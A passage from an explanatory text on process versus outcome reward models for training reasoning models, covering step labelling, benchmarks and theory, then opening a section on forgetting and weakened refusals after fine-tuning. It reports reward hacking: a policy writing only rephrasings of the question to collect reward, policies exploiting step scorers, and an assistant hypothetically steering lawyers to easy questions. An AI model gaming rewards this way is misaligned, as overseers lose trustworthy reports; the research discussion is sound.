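The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. In one hand-picked example, GPT-4 solved a trigonometry problem in 0.1% of attempts, or about two in 1,860, and the PRM still ranked a correct solution first. Majority voting is very unlikely to find an answer that rare. The PRM sometimes missed subtle counting mistakes.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large but lacked the carefully chosen mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, with one of three kinds of label: the large PRM's rating of each step, its rating of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer.

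Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Labelling whole solutions with the large PRM also worked better than labelling them by their final answers, because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right number by bad reasoning. In the same setting, the researchers estimated that active selection reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.6. Retraining the selecting model during data collection was unstable and brought no further benefit.

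Process supervision probably does better because step labels show where a solution went wrong. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning only that another attempt failed adds little information. The PRM also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. When choosing from 100 solutions, it solved 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model.

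These results concern choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not train GPT-4 against the PRM, so their results do not show whether step rewards also produce a better policy. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) said it was unknown how far the findings would apply outside mathematics.

### Automatic labels from repeated attempts

Few companies can pay for 800,000 expert judgements. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic estimate. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and measured it like this:

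1. Cut the solution off after the step.
2. Have a language model continue from there eight times.
3. Compare the eight final answers with the known answer.

If three of the eight continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a soft label of 3/8, or 0.375. A hard label is instead 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Researchers call this sampling method Monte Carlo estimation because it estimates a probability from random samples.

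Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions in this way. On 500 MATH problems, with 256 candidate solutions per problem from a DeepSeek model, their PRM picked a correct solution 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for majority voting. Their PRM also did better on MATH than one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to their larger dataset and to PRM800K's use of GPT-4 solutions, which differ from those of the open models they were testing.

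The method needs a lot of computing. Labelling every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM reduces this by looking only for the first wrong step. It tests a step near the middle, then searches the earlier or later half depending on the result. Four tests, or 32 continuations, are enough for ten steps.

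The labels are a bigger problem, because a model can recover from a wrong step. Suppose the assistant wrongly writes that the notice period is sixty days, but in three of eight continuations it looks for amendments and reaches the correct answer, ninety. The wrong step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1, the same hard label as a perfect step.

A step gets a hard label of "correct" if at least one of its continuations succeeds, so the chance of that label is calculated in the same way as pass@k. If the model recovers from a wrong step one time in five, the step has an 83% chance of being labelled "correct" with eight continuations and a 59% chance with four. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a step is sound but the model finishes the problem only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases, and the step is labelled "wrong".

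Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps from school mathematics problems by hand. With four continuations, the hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell when they used more continuations, apparently because more wrong steps had one that succeeded by luck.

### ProcessBench and what it revealed about the labels

Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team built ProcessBench to test whether a model can find the first error in a solution. It has 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems ranging from school to olympiad level. People with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first wrong step or confirmed that there was none. Three annotators had to agree, and the researchers dropped a solution if no three out of five did. That removed about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark may leave out some of the hardest cases.

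Solutions with correct final answers often contained reasoning errors. The share with an error was 3.5% for school problems and 51.8% for problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Rewarding only final answers therefore risks rewarding faulty reasoning. The same problem makes Monte Carlo labels less reliable, because they count any continuation with the right answer as a success.

The benchmark's score is an F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without errors. A PRM that marks every solution as correct scores 0, because its accuracy on the solutions with errors is 0.

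Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, also from the Qwen team, then compared three sources of step labels. They trained a PRM on each, starting from the same 7-billion-weight model, and tested it in two ways. One was ProcessBench, and the other was choosing the best of eight solutions on seven mathematics tests:

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
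|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72-billion-weight judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite its much smaller dataset. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels had an F1 of 74.0 on school problems but only 19.8 on Omni-MATH, where it accepted 54% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 86% for the PRM trained on human labels. This would be expected if Monte Carlo labelling often marks sound steps on hard problems as wrong.

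The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-eight, which gives credit for a right answer even when the reasoning is wrong. A PRM that penalises bad reasoning can lose points by rejecting a solution that reached the right answer by luck. The differences on best-of-eight are small, though, and none of the three PRMs beat majority voting, which got 66.2%. PRMs should be tested on how well they judge individual steps. In several public PRMs, the final step got the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were mainly judging the answer.

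To reduce the noise, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only when Monte Carlo estimation and the judge model agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels worked clearly better than soft ones. Requiring more than one successful continuation before labelling a step correct made the results worse, probably because more correct steps were labelled as wrong.

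The 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on such filtered data reached an F1 of 78.3. It was also the best of the PRMs they tested at spotting flawed reasoning behind a correct answer, but it caught only 58% of these cases. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reported very low ProcessBench scores for a PRM trained on automatically generated labels, and concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

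### Turning step scores into one number

To choose between two solutions, a trainer has to combine each one's step scores. The lease answer above has scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97. Suppose another answer has ten steps, each with a score of 0.9. The usual rules disagree about which is better:

| Rule | Four steps, one doubtful | Ten steps at 0.9 | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.36 | 0.35 | Four steps, narrowly |
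| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.90 | Ten steps |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.90 | Ten steps |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.90 | Four steps |

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores. If each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that every step is correct. This penalises long solutions, since every extra step with a score below 1 lowers the product. The minimum avoids this direct penalty but depends only on the weakest step. The choice made little difference in their experiment. With neutral steps counted as positive, they solved 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

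The method of combining step scores matters more with Monte Carlo labels, because each score then estimates the chance that the whole solution will end correctly. Suppose that chance is even and each of three steps scores 0.5. Multiplying the scores gives 0.125, which counts the same uncertainty three times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge model.

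The best rule also depends on the purpose. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used step scores to select solutions for training data and found that the mean worked better than the minimum or the sum. One badly scored step can distort the minimum, and the sum favours long solutions. For the contract assistant, the minimum has a practical advantage because a single unsupported claim can make an answer unusable, and the lowest score shows the lawyer which step to check.

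### Scorers that reason before they judge

The PRMs described so far score a step immediately. A generative PRM first writes out its reasoning about the step and then labels it, much as a generative reward model analyses a draft before scoring it. In the lease example, it might write that the assistant claims there are no amendments but never searched for any.

Early ProcessBench results favoured this approach. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, reached an F1 of 87.9 with only a prompt and no training on step labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a generative PRM for systems that search for documents. A step in such a system can be logically sound but unsupported by the retrieved passages, so the PRM has to check both logic and support.

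Training a generative PRM has usually required step labels or explanations from a stronger model. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong et al., September 2026) showed that labels for whole solutions can be enough to train one. In its method, TIPS, the model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and gives a final verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if this verdict is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforces the entire output, including the reasoning and the step labels, although the method never checks those labels.

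This can work because a model that examines the steps carefully is more likely to reach the right verdict. Fan and colleagues express the idea as a lower bound:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what is in R, the model's internal representation before it starts to reason. The right side starts with H(D | R), the uncertainty about the outcome D given R. It then subtracts H_b(P_e), the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate on D, and the uncertainty about D that would remain even if all the step labels were known.

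Suppose two outcomes are equally likely before the reasoning starts, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. With a 10% error rate, H_b is 0.47 bits. If the step labels leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If they leave 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Even a high bound doesn't guarantee that the model's printed step labels are right, so the method still needs a direct test.

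On ProcessBench, training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 reasoning model's score from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 72-billion-weight Qwen PRM and prompted GPT-5.4 (79.4) but below o1-mini. The gain depended on written reasoning, since a related model improved by 13.9 points in the first pass through the data when it reasoned before labelling, but by only 0.7 when it gave labels alone. Training helped much less with choosing answers. When picking from eight solutions, the untrained reasoning model chose correctly 72.8% of the time and the trained one 73.3%.

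The method can also fail without any sign in the reward. An older Qwen2.5 model kept getting better at judging whole solutions, while its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. They suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the outputs start to shorten.

Gains were smaller on a benchmark of tool-using agents, where the Qwen3 reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Agents often fail because they leave something out or gather too little evidence, and then no visible step is clearly wrong. The contract assistant's failure to look for amendments is this kind of mistake, so a company that tried TIPS would need to check the step labels against some from its lawyers.

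### Exact labels from planning problems

Another way to avoid both human labelling and noisy estimates is to use problems where a program can work out the value of every step. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, took 11 kinds of planning task, such as stacking blocks, delivering goods and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A formal language defines which actions are possible and what each one does. Planning software can therefore find the shortest solution from any position and compare each action with it:

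| Action | Label |
|---|---|
| Impossible in the current position | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Has to be undone later | 0.5 |
| Valid, but not on any shortest route | 0.75 |
| On a shortest route | 1 |

These labels handle recoverable errors much better than Monte Carlo estimation. A move that the solver must undo always gets 0.5, however good a language model is at recovering from it. Pisano and Navigli generated about a million steps this way and used templates to turn them into ordinary sentences.

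Adding the planning data to existing datasets and retraining PRMs raised the ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.0 with Math-Shepherd's noisy labels, but only from 60.6 to 62.9 with PRM800K. Further training of the strong 7-billion-weight Qwen PRM on the planning data barely changed its result. The PRM800K version gained more outside mathematics, where its average F1 rose from 27.6 to 33.5 on the non-mathematical part of a benchmark covering subjects such as medicine, physics and logic. That score is still too low to rely on, and some of the improvement may have come from volume, since the planning data made the training sets much larger.

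Some of the contract assistant's steps have exact answers too. A program can check whether it opened the right lease, whether a quoted sentence appears in the file and whether it ran a search for amendments. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for checking steps with programs where possible, because a PRM is a learned model whose mistakes a policy can exploit. The lawyers could then spend their time labelling the steps that interpret a clause, since no program can check those.

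## Is judging steps better than judging answers?

A process reward model (PRM) can pick a correct solution out of more than a thousand, but that doesn't settle whether a company should train its assistant on step rewards. Step labels usually cost more than answer labels, so they have to produce a better policy. The argument that they will rests on four premises:

1. Models often reach right answers by wrong steps, and a check on the answer rewards those attempts too.
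2. People, models or programs can judge steps reliably.
3. Feedback on steps shows where an attempt went wrong, so the policy needs fewer attempts to learn.
4. A step scorer is no easier to exploit than an answer check.

The evidence is strongest for the claim about wrong steps and weakest for the claim about exploitation.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and asked people to check 200 correctly answered problems per model for wrong steps.

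| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, from a prompted base model | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning against a PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The top two models gave about the same number of right answers, but the one trained only on final answers reached them by bad reasoning far more often. For example, when asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, it correctly answered 12 after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

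That comparison doesn't really test step feedback, because the second model imitated worked solutions and nobody judged its own steps. The bottom two rows are a closer test, and the PRM had no advantage in them. This is probably because the outcome reward model had also learned to judge steps. Uesato and colleagues trained it only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step was apparently easier for it than working out the answer. The PRM was also trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from the outcome model's weights, so the two models were probably very similar.

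An outcome reward model, unlike a program that only compares answers, can therefore provide some of the same information as step labels, at least in mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues expected feedback on answers and feedback on steps to differ more in other fields.

A chess experiment shows how far a model's answers can diverge from its reasoning. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models to compare several candidate moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and then name the best. A program checked these claims against a chess engine. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, reinforcement learning on the chosen move alone raised accuracy from 21.5% to 54.1%, but it reduced consistency, the share of positions in which the model chose the move its own analysis rated highest, from 97.8%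 to 31.2%. When the reward also covered the claims in the analysis, accuracy was 54.5% and consistency 98.5%. A Qwen model of similar size showed the same pattern, though its consistency fell less, from 96.1% to 72.1%.

So training on answers can make the written reasoning worse while the answers get better. This matters for the contract assistant because a lawyer will read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer. Sound reasoning also seems to help a system detect its weak answers. When Uesato and colleagues let the SFT model with a PRM skip the 30% of questions on which its best solution scored lowest, its error rate on the questions it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The reduction was about threefold for the model trained on final answers.

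### Whether anyone can judge a step

Uesato and colleagues had two people check each solution, with a correct solution for reference. Among the SFT model's solutions with right answers, 4.8% contained a wrong step if both raters had to find one, and 18.0% if one rater was enough. The 11.4% in the table averages over raters who often disagreed, even about school arithmetic. Labels from repeated attempts avoid human disagreement but introduce the noise described earlier.

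An agent's steps are harder to judge. If the contract assistant opens the insurance file before the lease, that might be a wasted move or a sensible precaution. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the correctness of a single action is often not clear-cut, so trainers estimate it from how the task turns out. Step labels made this way are a form of outcome label.

A judge model doesn't have to be very large, though. *DRT* (2026) used Qwen3 models of different sizes to judge steps while training a policy to reason about images and text. Every judge with 14 billion weights or more produced a policy that scored within a point of the one trained with a 235-billion-weight judge, and only the 8-billion-weight judge fell short. The larger judges did lead to shorter reasoning, which suggests that deciding whether a step is necessary takes a stronger judge than deciding whether it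 is correct.

### How much is lost by seeing only the outcome

Suppose the assistant takes ten steps and makes its only mistake at the eighth. With an outcome reward, GRPO lowers the probability of all ten. It can correct this for the other nine only when they appear in other attempts that succeed. It seems clear that labeling the eighth step as wrong would save many attempts.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the saving is limited in one important setting. They start with a fixed collection of n attempts, each with H steps and a single overall reward R. They then use least squares to fit step scores whose sum over each attempt is as close as possible to that attempt's R. A trainer can use the fitted scores as if someone had labelled the steps.

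The theorem limits how wrong these scores can be about a new policy π. Write J(π) for the policy's true average reward and Ĵ(π) for the average that the fitted scores predict. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a constant factor,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) √(C log(N/δ) / n)

where N is the number of scoring rules under consideration, which must include the true one. C measures coverage. For each step, situation and action, take how often the new policy ends up there and does that, and divide by how often the policy that produced the data did. C is the largest of these ratios. It is small if the data contain plenty of examples of everything the new policy does, even if no single attempt contains them all.

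For example, suppose a task has ten steps with two choices at each, and earlier choices don't affect the situation at later steps. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always makes the good choice. The new policy makes each good choice twice as often, so C is 2. But the old policy made all ten good choices in only one attempt in 1,024. Researchers had thought that outcome supervision might need data covering whole attempts, which would put 1,024 in the formula instead of 2. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is no harder statistically than step feedback, up to polynomial factors in H, because step feedback also needs the kind of coverage that C measures.

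The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. The fitted scores might be too high early in an attempt and too low later, and still add up to the right total. The proof deals with this in three moves:

1. Take a situation that many attempts in the data pass through. What happens after it doesn't depend on how the attempt got there. If the early errors varied from one attempt to another, the later errors couldn't adjust to cancel them, and the totals would vary too. Since the totals are nearly right, the error before that situation must be almost the same in every attempt, and so must the error after it.
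2. Situations where this fails must be rare in the data. The new policy can reach any of them at most C times as often, so they are rare for it as well.
3. The new policy therefore almost always moves between situations where the errors are stable. Linking these from the first step to the last shows that its total error is small.

The scores for individual steps may still be wrong. If every score at the third step is one point too high and every score at the seventh is one point too low, the totals don't change. The method can therefore compare policies correctly even if it misjudges which steps are at fault.

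A polynomial bound can also require a very large number of attempts. Because the bound multiplies H^(3/2) by a square root, keeping it at the same level when the number of steps doubles takes eight times as many attempts. The condition on C also fits language models poorly. Their situation is normally everything written so far, so two attempts that differ in one early word never reach the same situation again. C then becomes as large as the ratio for whole attempts, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO. Step feedback has the same coverage problem, so the comparison between judging steps and judging answers still holds, but the guarantee is too weak to be much use in practice.

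The theorem also addresses only how much data is needed, not how much computation. It assumes that someone can find the best-fitting scores and then a good policy for them, and either could take a great deal of computation. It also doesn't cover a policy that collects its own attempts as it learns, as in GRPO. For that setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a problem that existing methods solve efficiently with feedback on each step but that is fundamentally harder with feedback on outcomes alone. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether step feedback saves many attempts in practice.

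### Rewarding progress

In early experiments, automatically trained PRMs improved on outcome reward models by only 1 or 2%, as Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues noted in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). They thought the problem was the training labels, which used repeated attempts to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer after a step. A useless step therefore earned a high score if the work before it was good. They proposed rewarding how much each step changes that chance.

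In the lease example, suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of success before it starts:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward for the chance itself | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the lease | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Restates the question | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Finds the amendment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With the rewards in the third column, the assistant could collect another 0.40 every time it restated the question. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the chance of success itself, estimated with a strong model, the policy did learn to write only rephrasings of the question. Jia and colleagues later proved that rewarding progress, as measured with any fixed policy, leaves the best policy unchanged, while rewarding the chance of success can make a much worse policy look best.

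Someone still has to choose the model whose chances of success are measured, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. Using the policy itself as the prover adds nothing, because ordinary reinforcement learning already calculates this quantity from the outcomes. A very weak prover fails whatever the policy has written, and a very strong one succeeds regardless, so the results of neither distinguish good steps from bad ones.

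The measured progress of a step depends on the prover's strength. Suppose a step raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 0.1 to 0.3, and a best-of-n prover succeeds if any of its n attempts does. With n = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the measured progress is 0.42, about twice as much as with one attempt. With n = 32, the chance rises from 0.97 to almost 1, so the progress is only 0.03. In tests that used the scores to guide a search for solutions, a best-of-4 prover worked better for a 2-billion-weight Gemma model than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

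For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues added the progress reward to the usual outcome reward for a right answer and trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights on competition mathematics. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with the outcome reward alone, and the models matched the outcome-only results with about a sixth of the training. A 2-billion-weight prover worked best for both models, even though they soon outperformed it.

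Models trained with progress rewards also kept more variety in their attempts. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the model trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than the SFT model, the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. The model trained with progress rewards solved over 7% more problems than the outcome-only model at every number of attempts up to 128. It was rewarded for steps that made progress even when the attempt failed, which probably encouraged it to keep trying promising approaches that it had not yet completed.

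These results are consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem, because the progress labels came entirely from checking final answers, without any separate information about steps. The outcomes contained enough information, and turning them into step rewards helped an ordinary algorithm use it faster. However, the sixfold saving counts only the policy's training. It excludes labelling the steps for the scorer, which takes many further attempts, starting from every step of the sampled solutions.

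Robotics research has produced a similar result. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) derived step rewards automatically from successful and unsuccessful attempts. Using these rewards made training robot-control models about twice as fast as using outcome rewards alone, and training succeeded on many tasks where outcome rewards alone had failed.

### Exploiting the step scorer

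DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 but gave them up, for three reasons described in its January 2025 report, *DeepSeek-R1*. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a policy trained against a PRM inevitably learns to exploit it, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

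The report gives no measurements for this comparison, and DeepSeek cautioned that its failure didn't mean the approach couldn't work. DeepSeek's first two reasons apply less to tasks where a program can check the steps. The objection about exploitation is harder to answer, because a long solution gives the policy many chances to exploit a PRM's weaknesses, as the policy that rephrased the question did.

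Many later methods therefore keep the answer check. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using a PRM's scores as the main reward and uses a verifier to gate them. *Fin-PRM* (2025), a PRM for financial reasoning, learns from labels for both steps and whole solutions, because plausible steps can still lead to a wrong answer. Adding outcome labels can also make a PRM more useful for reinforcement learning. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* kept the step labels fixed and raised the number of outcome labels from one to nine per step label. Reinforcement learning results with the PRM improved from about 63.2% to 65.8%, although the PRM was hardly any better at finding errors.

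Uesato and colleagues, however, gave a good reason to prefer step feedback when the outcome is a person's opinion. If the contract assistant earned its reward from a monthly survey of the lawyers' satisfaction, it could raise its score by steering them towards easy questions. If someone instead rated each action on its merits at the time, a later change in the lawyers' habits wouldn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. This argument has little force when a program compares the answer with a known notice period.

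Rewarding the written reasoning also risks teaching the model to write whatever scores well, which would make the reasoning less informative about how the model reached its answer.

### Why experiments from 2026 disagree

Two recent studies tested step rewards on GSM8K with very small Qwen models and came to different conclusions. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO and varied only the reward. Their step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing too many steps. These are the results on 1,319 test problems:

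| Weight on steps | Weight on the final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

The ten-point gap between the two pure rewards is too large to come from the choice of test questions. But each figure comes from a single training run, and another run might have ended several points higher or lower. Palandye and colleagues suggest that conflicting signals caused the low score for the 0.1 mixture, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

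More right answers did not mean better reasoning. On a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the solutions from the model trained purely on steps were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model and 60% for the model with the 0.9 mixture. The steps-only model's solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions. These measurements contradict the abstract by Palandye and colleagues, which says that the steps-only model produced more valid steps. Giving some weight to the final answer seems to have kept the model from padding its solutions with extra calculations.

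When Kim and colleagues moved from chess to GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B, their combined reward gave almost the same accuracy as outcome rewards alone (76.3% against 76.0%). But the reasoning improved, with 90.5% of calculations arithmetically correct, against 65.8% for the model that had the same SFT and then outcome rewards alone. The final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning in 88.9% of cases, against 62.1%.

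The two models are almost equally small, so size can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the checkers used different information. Palandye and colleagues compared each calculation with a correct solution, so their reward gave the model information about how to solve the problem. Kim and colleagues' program checked only whether each calculation was arithmetically correct and whether the answer agreed with the reasoning. If a problem asks for the perimeter of a 20-by-15-foot room, the line "20 × 15 = 300" is correct arithmetic but the wrong calculation. Kim and colleagues' program would accept it, though comparing it with the correct solution would reveal the mistake.

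Kim and colleagues' outcome-only model was also more than 20 points better than Palandye and colleagues', which left less room for step rewards to improve it. Palandye and colleagues used only five attempts per question. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, all five attempts will fail 59% of the time, and the model learns nothing from an outcome reward when they do. Partial credit for steps can still separate the better attempts from the worse ones. Step rewards probably help accuracy most when right answers are rare and attempts are few.

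Larger models can gain too, if the checker is good. *PRIME* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to check the soundness of the reasoning as well as the answer. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion. Both gained over 8 points on the AIME 2024 competition. The checker was much larger than the models being trained and could reject solutions that had reached the right answer by luck.

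The task matters as well. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested several kinds of logical reasoning. On abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts, training on outcomes alone left the model worse than before training. Giving the steps a weight of just 0.2 fixed this. In Palandye and colleagues' experiment, a weight of 0.1 appeared to do harm, so a weight that works for one task and checker may not suit another.

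### Medicine, finance and agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics and games, where a step is usually right or wrong. In medicine, the procedure can matter as much as the result. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* points out that checking only the final action can reward an agent for reaching the right decision by a procedure that would fail in a slightly different case. For example, an agent rewarded for happening to choose a safe drug without asking about allergies can learn to skip the question, which is dangerous when a patient is allergic.

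Checkers built for mathematics may miss omissions like the contract assistant's failure to look for amendments. *MedPRMBench* (2026) lists 14 types of clinical error and reports that the standard tests of PRMs don't cover failures such as skipping a safety check or considering too few possible diagnoses.

One solution is to judge different kinds of step by different criteria. *FaithMed* (2026) uses a judge model to assess the opening step on how well it frames the question, a search on how well it gathers evidence, and an answer on other criteria. Once the model being trained has retrieved something, the judge also assesses how it appraises and applies the evidence. Training compares each step with others taken in similar circumstances. This design would suit contracts, because a good search for amendments has little in common with a good reading of a clause.

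The results in medicine are encouraging but depend on which model judges the steps. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) trained models to reason about medical images and compared several step judges. Step-aware training beat ordinary GRPO in most configurations. Using GPT-5-mini as the judge gave the best average results, ahead of a 27-billion-parameter medical model and a specialised medical PRM. General reasoning ability seems to have mattered more than medical training for spotting invalid steps.

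Work in finance is less informative so far. *Fin-PRM* is mainly useful for its design, which combines three separate scores into each step label and adds a judgement of the whole solution's correctness and knowledge.

For agents that analyse data, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that a policy trained with step rewards reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, better than either SFT or outcome rewards alone. The training curves suggest why. With outcome rewards, the policy's outputs became more alike and the reward stopped rising after 200 updates, whereas with step rewards the outputs stayed more varied and the reward kept rising. Step rewards also raised the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, which outcome rewards left unchanged.

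For the contract assistant, step rewards are most promising for checking actions that the answer can't show. The company could keep the check on the notice period and the clause number as the main reward, and give a smaller one when a program confirms that the assistant searched for amendments before answering. It should give this smaller reward only once per question, or the assistant may learn to repeat the search. If the assistant already finds the amendment in most attempts, the extra reward may not produce many more right answers, but it could still make the reasoning easier for a lawyer to trust.

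## Forgetting and weakened safeguards after specialisation

A contract assistant trained further on leases can get better at them but stop writing decent emails, or start helping with requests it used to refuse. This loss of earlier abilities or behaviour during further training is called forgetting, or often catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. InstructGPT's lower scores on translation and reading tests were an early example.

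### What counts as forgetting

A lower test score doesn't always mean that the model has lost an ability. After training on hundreds of two-line answers, a model may answer everything in two lines. If it still writes a full page when asked, only its default style has changed. A test may also accept answers only in a fixed form, such as "The answer is: B", so a model that now writes "B, under clause 4" will fail it even when B is correct.

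A tester can separate these cases by asking for the old style explicitly, putting a worked example in the prompt and reading some of the wrong answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, cite earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining brought back abilities that had seemed lost. But keeping to a requested format is also an ability. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found low to moderate forgetting after continued pretraining on specialist text, and the errors showed that the models had become worse at following constraints and formats.

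In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for changes that a formatting problem couldn't explain. They compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training on an unrelated task. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. The change in the SFT models therefore wasn't purely superficial, although a model whose representations change hasn't necessarily lost an ability.

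Some losses are too selective to call general forgetting. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), SFT only on counterexamples to false theorems raised a model's score on a general mathematics test from 13% to 55%, but its recognition of true theorems fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning with a different reward for abstaining then raised recognition to 66%. The training data contained no true theorems, so SFT had probably not erased the ability to recognise them.

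### Measuring gain and drop

The usual method is to run the same broad tests before and after training and compare the results with the improvement on the new task. Chen and colleagues define the gain as the rise in accuracy on the new task, and the drop as the average fall on M other tests:

drop = (1/M) Σ (accuracy before − accuracy after)

Suppose the assistant's accuracy on lease questions rises 30 points, from 50% to 80%, while its scores on three other tests fall from 70% to 68%, from 60% to 45% and from 80% to 79%. The average drop on those three tests is (2 + 15 + 1) / 3, or 6 points, which doesn't show how serious the 15-point loss on the second test is.

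Each training run produces a gain on the new task and a drop in earlier abilities, and both depend on settings such as the learning rate. A fair comparison of two methods therefore needs many runs of each. Researchers plot the runs and keep those that no other run of the same method beats on both measures. The line through each method's remaining runs, called its Pareto frontier, shows how much forgetting accompanies a given gain.

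### SFT compared with reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison measures something slightly different. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-weight Llama model on one version of a task and tested it on another. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". These are the results for the text-only versions:

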